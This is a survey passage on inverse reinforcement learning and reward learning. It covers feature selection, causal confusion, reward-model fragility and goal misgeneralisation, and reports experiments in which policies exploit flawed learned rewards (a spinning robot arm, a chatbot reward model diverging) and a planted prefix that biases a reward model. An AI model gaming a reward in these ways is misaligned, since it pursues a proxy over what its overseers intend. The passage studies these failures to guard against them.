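|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

The first two columns of rewards cover the roads in the recordings, where all three candidates agree. In a town with a choice between a paved dark road and a lit dirt road, the paved road has the higher reward under the weights (1, 0), and the lit road has the higher reward under (0, 1). If the driver only cares about paving and the learner has chosen (0, 1), the regret is 1. If the true weights are (3, −2), perhaps because streetlights dazzle this driver, the same learner's regret is 5.

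Watching the driver choose between those two roads would resolve the ambiguity, because the log-odds of the choice would be $w_p-w_l$. Without such a choice, resolving it requires something besides the recordings, such as a penalty on large weights or a person who knows what the driver cares about.

### Missing and surplus features

Now suppose the driver cares only about lighting, but the learner's list of features contains only paving. The learner infers a weight of 1 for paving and fits the recordings perfectly. In the new town it ranks the paved dark road higher, and even after observing the driver take the lit one, it cannot represent the reason. The missing feature can be detected only when lighting varies and paving stays the same. Between two paved roads, one lit and one dark, this learner predicts an even split, while the driver takes the lit one 73% of the time.

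A missing feature can also distort the weights of the features that are present. Arora and Doshi describe an example from Silver and colleagues' work on off-road driving, in which one demonstrated route included a detour that no weighting of the available terrain features could make optimal. Because the learning method assumed an optimal expert, it reduced the penalty for crossing grass to account for the detour. This affected the routes it chose elsewhere.

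Surplus features cause the opposite problem. Suppose a driver is recorded choosing between two roads five times, and we have a list of 100 irrelevant features, such as having a bakery. Each time, chance decides which road has each feature. A feature has a 1 in 32 chance of being on the chosen road all five times, so about three will seem to explain the driver's choices perfectly. About three more will be on the rejected road every time and look like things the driver avoids. Twenty choices would almost certainly rule out all of these coincidences, but they would not show whether the driver prefers paving or lighting if the town lights only its paved roads.

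Longer feature lists also weaken the guarantees. Arora and Doshi report that, for linear rewards with bounded features, the error bound of several standard methods grows in proportion to the number of features $k$, while for maximum-entropy methods it grows with $\log k$. Going from 100 features to 200 doubles the first bound but raises the second by about 15%.

A list of features can include every relevant property but lack a necessary combination of them. For example, a driver might like to go fast except near police cars, where speeding is worth −1 instead of 1. A weighted sum of "fast" and "near police" adds the same amount for speed everywhere, so it can't represent this preference. It needs a third feature, "fast *and* near police", with a weight of −2. With dozens of features, there are far too many combinations to list by hand, and researchers began to automate the search around 2010.

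### Building combinations from components

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a large collection of simple yes-or-no components and combine the relevant ones into features with "and". Their method, FIRL, begins with no features. In each round, it finds a reward that explains the demonstrations, then fits a *regression tree* to that reward. The tree sorts states into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns one number to each group. Every path through the tree is a combination such as "fast, and near police", and these combinations become the features for the next round. FIRL keeps the tree as small as it can, so components that don't help explain the expert's behaviour are dropped.

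The method assumes that the designer's components include everything relevant and that the expert is exactly optimal. If both assumptions hold, the learned reward can be used in any similar environment where the same components make sense.

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway, where a "lawful" expert drove fast but avoided speeding in the right-hand lane. *Boosting*, a rival method, also builds new features from old ones but has no step for discarding irrelevant ones.

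| Method | Mispredictions | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosting, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Boosting, starting from all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Weighted sum (maximum margin planning) | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Weighted sum (Abbeel and Ng) | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |

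With the weighted sums and ordinary boosting, the cars drove at close to the minimum speed of 1. Levine and colleagues blame boosting's failure on the large number of irrelevant features. Starting boosting from a single relevant feature raised the average speed to exactly the expert's, but the car still sped in the right-hand lane at times. The average speed can therefore match the expert's even when the learned reward lacks the rule the expert was following.

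The researchers published videos of the learned policies on a stretch of highway outside the training data, and the videos show the same failures. They are weak evidence of transfer, but a year later the same three researchers tested transfer more systematically, with FIRL as one of the baselines.

### Learning how relevant each feature is

FIRL sorts states into groups with sharp boundaries. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the groups with a measure of similarity. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, here over possible rewards. Under it, the rewards of two states with feature vectors $x$ and $x'$ vary together according to

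$$k(x,x')=c\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j\,(x_j-x_j')^2\Big),$$

where $c$ sets the overall scale and $\lambda_j$ is the *relevance* of feature $j$. If two states differ by 2 in a feature with relevance 1, and in nothing else, their rewards have a correlation of only 0.14. With relevance 0.01 the correlation is 0.98, so the feature hardly matters.

The method, GPIRL, picks a set of reference states and adjusts their rewards together with the relevance of each feature. The aim is to make the demonstrations likely under a soft-optimal expert while keeping the reward function simple and few features relevant. A new state's reward is a weighted combination of the reference states' rewards, with the most weight on states whose relevant features are similar. Unlike FIRL, GPIRL can treat an odd action as a mistake. It assumes that the reward changes smoothly with the features, although a variant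 allows for sudden jumps. The search can also get stuck in poor solutions, and the variant needed random restarts to find good ones reliably.

The paved and lit roads show what this kind of selection can and can't do. If the only roads in the training environment are paved and lit or neither, the similarity between them depends only on $\lambda_p+\lambda_l$, the sum of the two relevances. The penalty that Levine and colleagues found to work best is

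$$\log(1+\lambda_p)+\log(1+\lambda_l)=\log(1+\lambda_p+\lambda_l+\lambda_p\lambda_l).$$

For a fixed sum of relevances, this is lowest when one of them is zero. The method therefore drops either paving or lighting, but the data don't determine which.

### Tests in new environments

To test transfer, Levine and colleagues learned a reward in one environment, computed its optimal policy in four new random environments, and measured the regret under the true reward. They repeated each test eight times.

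The first environment was a grid of 32 by 32 cells containing coloured objects. The true reward was positive in cells both within 3 steps of one colour and within 2 steps of a second, negative in the other cells within 3 steps of the first colour, and zero elsewhere. The other colours did not affect the reward. The features gave distances to the nearest object of each colour, and the new environments had the objects in different places. With 16 or more demonstrations of 8 steps each, GPIRL's reward performed as well as the true one. With 32 demonstrations, it continued to perform well as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12.

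FIRL did worse because it assumes the expert is optimal. This expert made mistakes, so FIRL built an overly complex reward under which those mistakes were optimal. Its ability to create new features gave it more ways to fit the noise. A standard maximum-entropy method with a weighted sum was too simple, since no weighted sum could express the true reward.

The second environment was a three-lane highway. The expert drove as fast as possible, but never at more than double the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. On the training highway, with yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only slightly better than its rivals, but on new highways it was far better. Levine and colleagues conclude that the rival methods had learned a reasonable reward for the original road but had expressed it in terms of the wrong features.

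That gap is a good reason to test rewards outside the environment where they were learned. The size of GPIRL's lead is less informative, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums. They expect the simpler methods to do about as well when a good set of features is already known.

### Features that people can read

A list of relevances doesn't specify how the features combine. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) returned to explicit combinations and put a probability distribution over them. Its prior, the *Indian buffet process*, allows any number of combinations but makes large numbers unlikely, so nobody has to specify in advance how many features the reward has. A random search proposes small changes, such as adding a component to a combination, negating it or adjusting a weight, and tends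 to keep those that explain the behaviour better. The method models the expert as Boltzmann-rational, which allows for mistakes. Like FIRL, it relies on a person to supply every relevant component.

In a similar grid of coloured objects, the true reward was 1 near both of the first two colours, −2 near the first without the second, and 0 elsewhere. The method found four features, where FIRL needed 21:

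| Weight | Feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Colour 1 within 3 cells, colour 2 within 2 |
| −11.53 | Colour 1 within 3 cells, colour 2 not within 2 |
| −7.29 | Colour 1 within 3 cells, colour 2 not within 2, colour 3 within 9 |
| 0.51 | Colour 3 not within 9 cells |

The first two features are exactly right, but the other two are unnecessary because colour 3 has no effect on the true reward. The learned reward assigns −18.82 to being near colour 1 without colour 2 if colour 3 is also nearby, and −11.02 if it isn't. Anyone who knows the task can quickly spot this mistake in the table, which would be much harder with a Gaussian process.

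Choi and Kim tested transfer on ten new grids for each of ten training grids. Their method did about as well as GPIRL when the demonstrations were optimal, and better than both GPIRL and FIRL when the expert acted at random a fifth of the time. On a simulated highway, it did slightly worse than GPIRL. They also applied it to 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, on a network of 20,531 road segments, with components that included road type, speed limit and turn angle. The features and weights did not depend on the destination, so the same reward could predict trips to new destinations.

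### Learning features with a deep network

All of these methods start from a list of features written by a person. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which can represent a much wider range of rewards than features joined by "and". Training raises the reward in states the expert visits more often than the current policy does, and lowers it in states the policy visits more often. This difference in visits is also used to adjust the network's earlier layers, so the network learns its features and its reward together.

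A network can also take the raw state as input, such as positions and angles, so that nobody has to list features. Two situations then almost never have identical inputs, and which ones the network treats as alike depends on its internal representation. Instead of relying on a list of features, this approach relies on data varied enough to show what doesn't matter. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, point out that this takes many demonstrations, because otherwise the network relies on irrelevant parts of the state that happened to accompany the behaviour. The next section covers experiments on such spurious features.

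### Asking a person to teach the missing feature

People often notice a missing feature before the learner detects it. Suppose a robot arm carries a mug across a desk, and its reward depends only on the mug's height and distance from the robot's owner. The owner pushes the arm sideways, away from a laptop. If the push changes neither height nor distance, every set of weights on those features gives the old and new paths the same reward. The robot can treat the push as a mistake or infer that its list of features is incomplete.

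Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, based a method on the second conclusion. When the available features cannot explain a correction, the robot asks the person to teach the missing one. The person guides the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to the far side of the desk. The earlier of any two points on the path is taken to have more of the feature, so a path with 20 recorded points provides 190 comparisons. A network learns the feature from these comparisons, and ordinary corrections or demonstrations then determine its weight.

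The alternative is to ask for demonstrations of the whole task and train a deep network to infer the missing feature from them. In tests with a physical robot arm, Bobu and colleagues found that teaching the feature directly needed less data and produced a reward that generalised better. This seems plausible, since a demonstration of the whole task mixes the laptop with everything else the person cares about.

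However, the robot asks only after it receives a correction. If nobody puts a laptop on the desk during training, the person has no reason to push the arm, so the robot does not ask.

### Using language to say what matters

People can also just say what they care about. Hwang and colleagues collect demonstrations together with short instructions, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and ask a large language model which parts of the robot's state the instruction concerns. The answer is a *mask* $m$, with $m_j=1$ if component $j$ matters and 0 if it doesn't. Training then minimises the usual maximum-entropy loss plus

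$$\lambda\sum_{s}\sum_j(1-m_j)\,\big|R(s^{(j)})-R(s)\big|,$$

where $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to component $j$. The reward pays a penalty if it changes when an irrelevant component does.

This breaks the tie in the two-roads example. If the driver says "I want a smooth road" and the mask marks lighting as irrelevant, the penalty is proportional to $|w_l|$. The weights (1, 0) fit the recordings as well as any others and have no penalty, so the learner chooses them. But if the language model wrongly marks paving as irrelevant, the learner chooses (0, 1). Those weights also fit the recordings perfectly, so the recordings can't reveal the mistake.

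Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that hands over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers. A simulated user could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, which gives 242 preferences. The researchers trained on 40 of these, adapted the model to 30 others, and checked how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two trajectories with the objects in new places. A baseline that received the instruction but no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the masked method.

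They also tried setting the masked components to zero. This worked well with perfect masks but badly with the language model's masks, because the reward could never use a component that a mask had wrongly removed. With a penalty, clear evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh the mask.

The masks have the same two types of error as before. *Precision* is the share of the components marked relevant that are actually relevant, so low precision means surplus features. *Recall* is the share of the relevant components that the mask includes, so low recall means missing features.

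| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |

When instructions were clear, the language model never left out a relevant component, but about a fifth of the components it included were irrelevant. To clarify an ambiguous instruction, a second language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. For example, if the arm curved away from the table, "Stay away" probably meant the table. This removed many irrelevant components but also left out slightly more of the relevant ones, which is the worse error when the demonstrations don't show whether a component matters.

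The clarified instruction was correct 76.4% of the time on average. For the reward-learning test, the researchers used the clarifications from the most accurate of five attempts. A robot in someone's home couldn't do that, so the improvement they report from clarification is probably somewhat too high.

On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences, the method reduced regret by 44.8% compared with the baseline, and by 59.4% with perfect masks. The learned reward was used only to select the best of a fixed set of recorded trajectories. A planner that generated its own trajectories would have more opportunities to find one that the learned reward overrates.

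### Has the problem only moved?

Inverse reinforcement learning was supposed to spare designers from writing a reward by hand, but having to list features instead arguably leaves them with the difficult part. Both FIRL and Choi and Kim's method need a list that includes every relevant feature, and a designer who could guarantee that would already know a lot about the reward.

One reply is that listing the features is easier than writing the reward, because the designer doesn't need to know the weights, or even which features matter, as long as the relevant ones are on the list. With GPIRL, for example, the list could contain distances to a dozen colours when only two mattered. The same features can also serve many people, since five were enough to describe all 242 preferences in the mug task.

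Features are also easier to check than weights. A person can see whether a road is lit, but to judge whether lighting deserves a weight of 0.4, they would have to consider how it trades off against everything else and what the car would do as a result.

These replies work best against surplus features, since someone reading Choi and Kim's four features can cross out colour 3. They are weaker against missing features, because checking a list doesn't show what it leaves out. They also don't help when the driver cares about both paving and lighting, because both features then belong on the list and the learner still needs to see a choice that separates them.

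Unlike demonstrations and corrections, language lets people mention things that aren't present. Almost any driver would say that pedestrians matter, even if the test track has none. But the car also has to be able to use that answer. In Hwang and colleagues' method, for example, the masks can only select from numbers already in the robot's state, so mentioning pedestrians would help only if the state included their positions.

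## Rewards that fit the demonstrations and mislead elsewhere

A learner that rewards lighting instead of paving does no harm until it reaches a road with only one of the two. Such roads can become common after training even if they were missing from the recordings, because training steers the policy towards whatever the learned reward overrates. A mistake about a rare situation can therefore determine what the policy does most of the time.

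### How a wrong reward passes its test

Suppose a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. Let $x$ be the distance in centimetres from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward is $-|x|$, which is highest at the mouth. The spoon approaches from the front in every recording, so $x$ is never negative and a learned reward of $-x$ fits the recordings perfectly.

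A policy trained on $-x$ can go wrong once the spoon passes the mouth. At the mouth, both rewards are 0, but 30 cm behind it, the learned reward is 30 and the true reward is −30. The best policy under the learned reward therefore carries the food past the patient's mouth and behind their head. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed a less clear-cut version of this failure in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

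The standard check on a learned reward is to hold back some of the data and count how often the reward ranks the held-back trajectories correctly. This check can't detect the mistake, because the spoon approaches from the front in the held-back recordings too. Even if 1% of the recordings ended with the spoon behind the head, 98% of random pairs would include none of those recordings. The wrong reward would therefore still rank at least 98% of pairs correctly, even though the policy trained on it ends behind the head every time.

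Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch*. They prove that a low enough average error on the data guarantees low regret, but that no single threshold works for every data distribution, because a large error in a rare situation adds little to the average. For example, an average error of 0.01 allows an error of 100 in a situation that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, and a policy may spend all its time in that situation. If no situation is rarer than that, an average error of 0.0001 rules out an error above 1 in any situation.

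### Causal confusion in three robot tasks

*Causal confusion* means relying on features that accompany an outcome in the training data without causing it. Researchers first studied it in behavioural cloning, and *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) adapts an example from that work. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a learner might infer a reward for braking when the light is on, even though the light doesn't cause the driver to brake. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls causal confusion in reward learning *reward confusion*.

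Tien and colleagues studied this problem in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient or scratch an itch. Each task had a predefined true reward. To get trajectories of varying quality, they mixed random actions into an expert policy, then used the true reward to generate 52,326 preferences between pairs of trajectories. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from these preferences, then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

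| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward of the first policy | Learned reward of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the learned reward was at fault, because it favoured the bad policy over the successful one in all three tasks. If the only problem had been that reinforcement learning failed to find a good policy, the successful policy would have scored higher under the learned reward too.

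In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning produced speeds far beyond those in the data, so even with that small weight, it earned more reward than reaching the target. Removing speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching policy. This didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which is needed to compute the reward.

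In another comparison, Tien and colleagues left information about the food out of the reward network's input. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the input included the food. A policy that also lacked this information but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time. So a robot may need less information to do a task well than a learned reward needs to evaluate whether it did.

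Higher held-out accuracy didn't reliably mean a better policy. With simulated users who made errors, one reward function with 99.5% accuracy produced a worse policy than another that was trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. Penalising policies for straying from the training data made performance even worse, because the policy exploited the penalty as well.

### From preferences to demonstrations

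Tien and colleagues learned rewards from preferences rather than demonstrations, but the failure only requires a reward learned from a limited range of situations and a policy trained on that reward. Demonstrations often cover an even narrower range. A skilled person never folds up their arm and spins, so recordings of them contain no direct evidence that spinning is bad.

Many methods for learning from demonstrations, however, have a safeguard that this experiment lacked. AIRL and maximum-entropy methods lower the reward wherever the current policy goes more often than the expert. If the spoon went behind the patient's head, the reward for being there would fall. This should catch many mistakes in the training environment. But it can't separate paving from lighting if every road there has both or neither, so mistakes of this kind would remain until the robot or car moved somewhere new.

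### Training a fresh policy on an old reward

Preference-based methods can add a similar safeguard by collecting new comparisons as the policy improves. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a learned reward still works without the policy it was trained with. The researchers froze the reward, trained a new policy on it from scratch, and scored both policies by the true reward. As in the robot tasks, a computer generated the preferences.

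The experiments on half-cheetah, a running task, all used 2,000 comparisons but varied how long the original policy trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps. Each training length was tested with ten learned rewards and five new policies trained on each reward. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that this happened because the original policy became good too quickly. With 8 million steps of training, most of the comparisons were between good runs, and few showed how a bad run becomes a good one. A new policy starts out bad, so it begins where the reward had the least data. Longer training did not do the same damage in a small grid environment.

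The problem is clearer in a larger grid with an inside room, where the agent earned its reward, and an outside room. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room, and the rewards the network assigned there were close to arbitrary. Sometimes the network gave an outside cell a higher reward than any inside cell, and the new policy went there. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

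Averaging the rewards of five separately trained networks solved the problem in this grid, and every new policy did at least as well as the original. The networks make different mistakes in the outside room, so averaging makes a very high reward there less likely. If the mistakes were independent, averaging five networks would reduce their spread to 45% of a single network's. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so testing only those policies would not have revealed the difference.

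Rewards learned from demonstrations can work better. McKinney and colleagues describe a method by Ni and colleagues whose learned rewards trained new policies to match the expert. The reward that Fu and colleagues learned for a maze still worked after the wall moved.

### Inspecting the reward itself

Michaud and colleagues tried to find such mistakes by examining the reward function before training a policy on it. They made the learning problem easier than usual by giving the network the true reward for every step an expert took, but the learned rewards still worked in unexpected ways.

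In one grid, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a green block, which was in the top left or bottom right corner. A *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an input that most affect a network's output, showed that the reward network relied almost entirely on the picture *after* each move. But the true reward also depends on the picture before the move, since the agent covers the block when it reaches it. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, giving 0 if a green block was visible and 1 if not.

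The researchers tested whether the network had learned this shortcut by giving it images that never occur in the game, and the results confirmed that it had. The network gave a reward close to 1 when the image had no blocks, about 0 when it had two blocks and the agent had just reached one of them, and a large negative reward when it had many blocks.

Yet the reward trained a good policy in a grid with two blocks. Reaching one block left the other visible, which gave a reward of about 0. The reward was slightly negative everywhere else, so reaching a block was the best option. The same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the blocks, because the agent would head straight for it.

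The same thing happened in Atari games. In the submarine game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display. In Breakout, it depended on the ball, because the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful. Inspecting the learned rewards therefore suggests that removing the display would cause more trouble in Seaquest than in Breakout. The average returns under the true reward were as follows.

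| Game | Learned reward, score shown | Learned reward, score hidden | True reward, score shown | True reward, score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 712 | 540 | 1746 | 934 |
| Breakout | 141.9 | 90.1 | 360.3 | 258.5 |

Hiding the score reduced the return of the policy trained on the learned reward by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout. It also hurt policies trained on the true reward, so hiding the score seems to make the games harder to learn for reasons other than its effect on the learned reward. Michaud and colleagues conclude that inspecting a learned reward can show what it depends on, but not whether a change in its output will change the best policy.

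### Adding reasons to preferences

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that learns a reward function from people's preferences between trajectories and their short reasons for those preferences, such as "the cube is larger".

A network turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi$, and a fixed language model turns the task description and the reason into vectors $\theta$ and $\psi$. The reward is $\phi\cdot\theta$. ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

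$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

Training makes the reward from $\phi_\parallel$ explain the preference. A stricter version, ReCouPLe-EC, also pushes the reward from $\phi_\perp$ to be equal for the two trajectories. The looser ReCouPLe-IC only pushes the reward from $\phi_\parallel$ to account for more of the difference. Another penalty keeps the reward from $\phi_\parallel$ from making up the whole reward.

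The main test used a simulated robot that had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and blue for pushing and placing. Testing swapped the colours. With camera images as input, all the methods below ranked at least 83% of pairs correctly in the original colours, but their accuracy was very different after the swap.

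| Method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from one task | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| Preferences from all four tasks | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| All four tasks with reasons (ReCouPLe-EC) | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

An accuracy of 5.3% is far below chance, so the learned reward for pulling followed colour almost perfectly. Adding tasks with the opposite colours helped even without reasons, which fits the earlier results on varied environments. Reasons helped further because the same direction, "larger", has to explain the preferences in every task, and neither red nor blue alone can do that. With only one task and perfectly matched colours, the network could still use redness to represent "larger".

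The benefit was smaller when the input was a list of positions and other numbers instead of images. With four tasks, reasons raised accuracy on picking from 70.7% to 77.3% but lowered it on pulling from 90.7% to 86.0%. In a different set of tasks, the researchers swapped background colours that had matched the preferences. Accuracy on pushing was 23.3% for preferences from one task and 79.3% for ReCouPLe-IC. On a task the learner had never seen, reasons raised accuracy only from 54.7% to 66.3%.

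People may not want to explain every choice, but with reasons for only a quarter of the preferences, ReCouPLe-EC still reached 78.3% on picking after the colour swap in a version without images, compared with 54.0% for preferences from one task. However, a computer generated all the preferences and reasons, and the reasons were correct. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable. They also trained their policies on recorded trajectories, so the policies had less freedom than the spinning arm to find new situations where the reward is too high.

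### Separating useful features in language models

Reward models for chatbots face the same problem. They learn from people's preferences between answers and may come to reward length or a stock phrase. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, a method that needs neither reasons nor a list of suspect features.

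CausalRM compresses a language model's representation of an answer into two parts, one for features that should affect the reward and one for everything else. It computes the reward from the first part only. A second predictor predicts the preference from the other part, and training adjusts the representation to make this predictor fail. The original representation must be recoverable from the two parts together, so the model can't simply discard information.

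On data like the training data, CausalRM ranked 70.1% of pairs of mathematical solutions correctly, compared with 67.9% for a standard reward model. On five other mathematics datasets, CausalRM ranked 85.6% correctly and the standard model 83.0%. Both models did better on these five datasets, so they were apparently easier. For conversations, CausalRM scored 72.3% against the standard model's 70.6% on data like the training data, and 62.3% against 59.7% on other datasets.

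Yang and colleagues then trained language models on these rewards and two others, GoalRM and InfoRM, which also try to improve the representation. The table shows results for the five unfamiliar mathematics datasets.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Correct final answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

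The language model answered 80.0% correctly before this training. The standard model, GoalRM and InfoRM differ by less than one percentage point in ranking accuracy, but the language models trained with them differ by almost 39 points in the share of correct answers. As with the robot arms, ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the final policy. During training on InfoRM, the predicted reward and the share of correct answers diverged sharply.

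In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues planted a spurious feature by putting the words "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, 30% of both had the prefix. Compared with training on clean data, the standard model's accuracy on conversations like those in training fell by 11.4 points, and CausalRM's fell by 1.7. The researchers call this a test of sycophancy, but a stock opening is much easier to isolate than a habit of agreeing with the user.

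The prefix also didn't perfectly predict which answer people preferred. If the researchers added it independently to each answer, it was on both answers or neither in 32% of training pairs, and only on the rejected answer in another 4%. These pairs show that the prefix isn't what people prefer. If every preferred answer had carried the prefix and no rejected answer had, it would have predicted the preferences perfectly, and nothing in CausalRM's training would have identified it as spurious.

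### When the reward was right

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal after training on the correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but pursues the wrong goal.

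A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), compared a trained agent with a baseline that moved right and jumped at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the baseline in 55.50%. The agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

A wrong reward and a misgeneralised goal can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one car trains on a reward that wrongly favours lit roads. Another trains on a correct reward for paved roads, but all the paved roads in its training are lit, and its policy learns to follow the lights. Both cars will competently take a lit dirt road in a new town. The same coincidence in the training data caused both failures. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to the ambiguity that Amin and Singh called experimental unidentifiability.

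We can tell whether the policy or the reward is at fault by scoring the behaviour with the reward used to train the policy. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores 0, so the policy is at fault. The spinning arm scored 45.0 under its learned reward while the successful policy scored 3.4, so the reward was at fault. Both faults can occur together if a policy misgeneralises a reward that was already wrong.

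Retraining the policy on the same reward in the new environment can correct a misgeneralised goal, but if the reward is wrong, more training will only make the policy better at pursuing it. In CoinRun, more varied training levels can prevent goal misgeneralisation. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

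An agent's internal value estimates are not a reliable guide to the goal its policy pursues. Langosco and colleagues' agent included a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each state to guide the policy's training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic and the policy had learned different goals, and neither matched the reward they were trained on.

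### Testing a reward before use

One way to check a learned reward without knowing the true one is to train a policy on it, then use it to score both the policy and the demonstrations. If the demonstrations score higher, the policy's training has failed. If the policy scores far higher, either it has outperformed the expert or the learned reward is wrong, and a person should watch what the policy does. This check would have flagged the spinning arm.

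Starting the policy from scratch makes this a stronger test, because the new policy is clumsy at first and visits states that the original one stopped visiting long ago. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested imperfect hand-written rewards that had been corrected using feedback. New policies trained on them were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar control and a pandemic. But a policy for blood-sugar control got worse when it trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. A reward that passes a short test may therefore fail when a policy trains on it for longer.

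Retraining in the same environment can't reveal mistakes that only matter elsewhere. To find those, the tester has to change the environment, for example by changing the colours, moving the coin or rewiring the buttons. These tests only cover changes that somebody thought of. Anyone who suspects that colour might mislead the learner can also vary the colours in training, but should then test with a different change.

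Researchers who know the true reward can also measure how far the learned one is from it. The measure called EPIC first removes potential shaping and differences in scale, which don't affect the optimal policy. It then compares the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the adjusted rewards, the distance is

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

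which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The distance between two rewards depends heavily on the coverage distribution. For the feeding robot, the rewards $-x$ and $-|x|$ have a distance of 0 if the spoon is always in front of the mouth. If the spoon is equally likely to be in front or behind, their correlation is 0 and the distance is about 0.71. Tien and colleagues found the same effect. On the training data, rewards learned from error-prone users were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect users, but they were further from it on the states that the trained policies visited.

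A larger distance from the true reward doesn't always mean a worse policy either. In McKinney and colleagues' small grid, the distance began to grow after 400,000 steps, but new policies trained on the learned reward did no worse. Michaud and colleagues point out that EPIC needs the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks.

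## Regularisation and what it selects

When several rewards fit the demonstrations, a learner has to output one. Writers usually call whatever determines this choice *regularisation*, but they also use the term for the entropy bonus in the soft-optimal model, which has a different purpose.

The entropy bonus is part of the expert's assumed goal, so it affects which rewards fit the demonstrations. If the expert is soft-optimal, the reward can vary only through the choice of shaping potential, whereas if the expert is exactly optimal, the whole reward table can vary within limits.

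A penalty on the reward leaves the feasible set as it was and picks one member of it. If $L(w)$ measures how badly the weights $w$ fit the demonstrations, the learner minimises

$$L(w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $\Omega(w)$ is the penalty, such as the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

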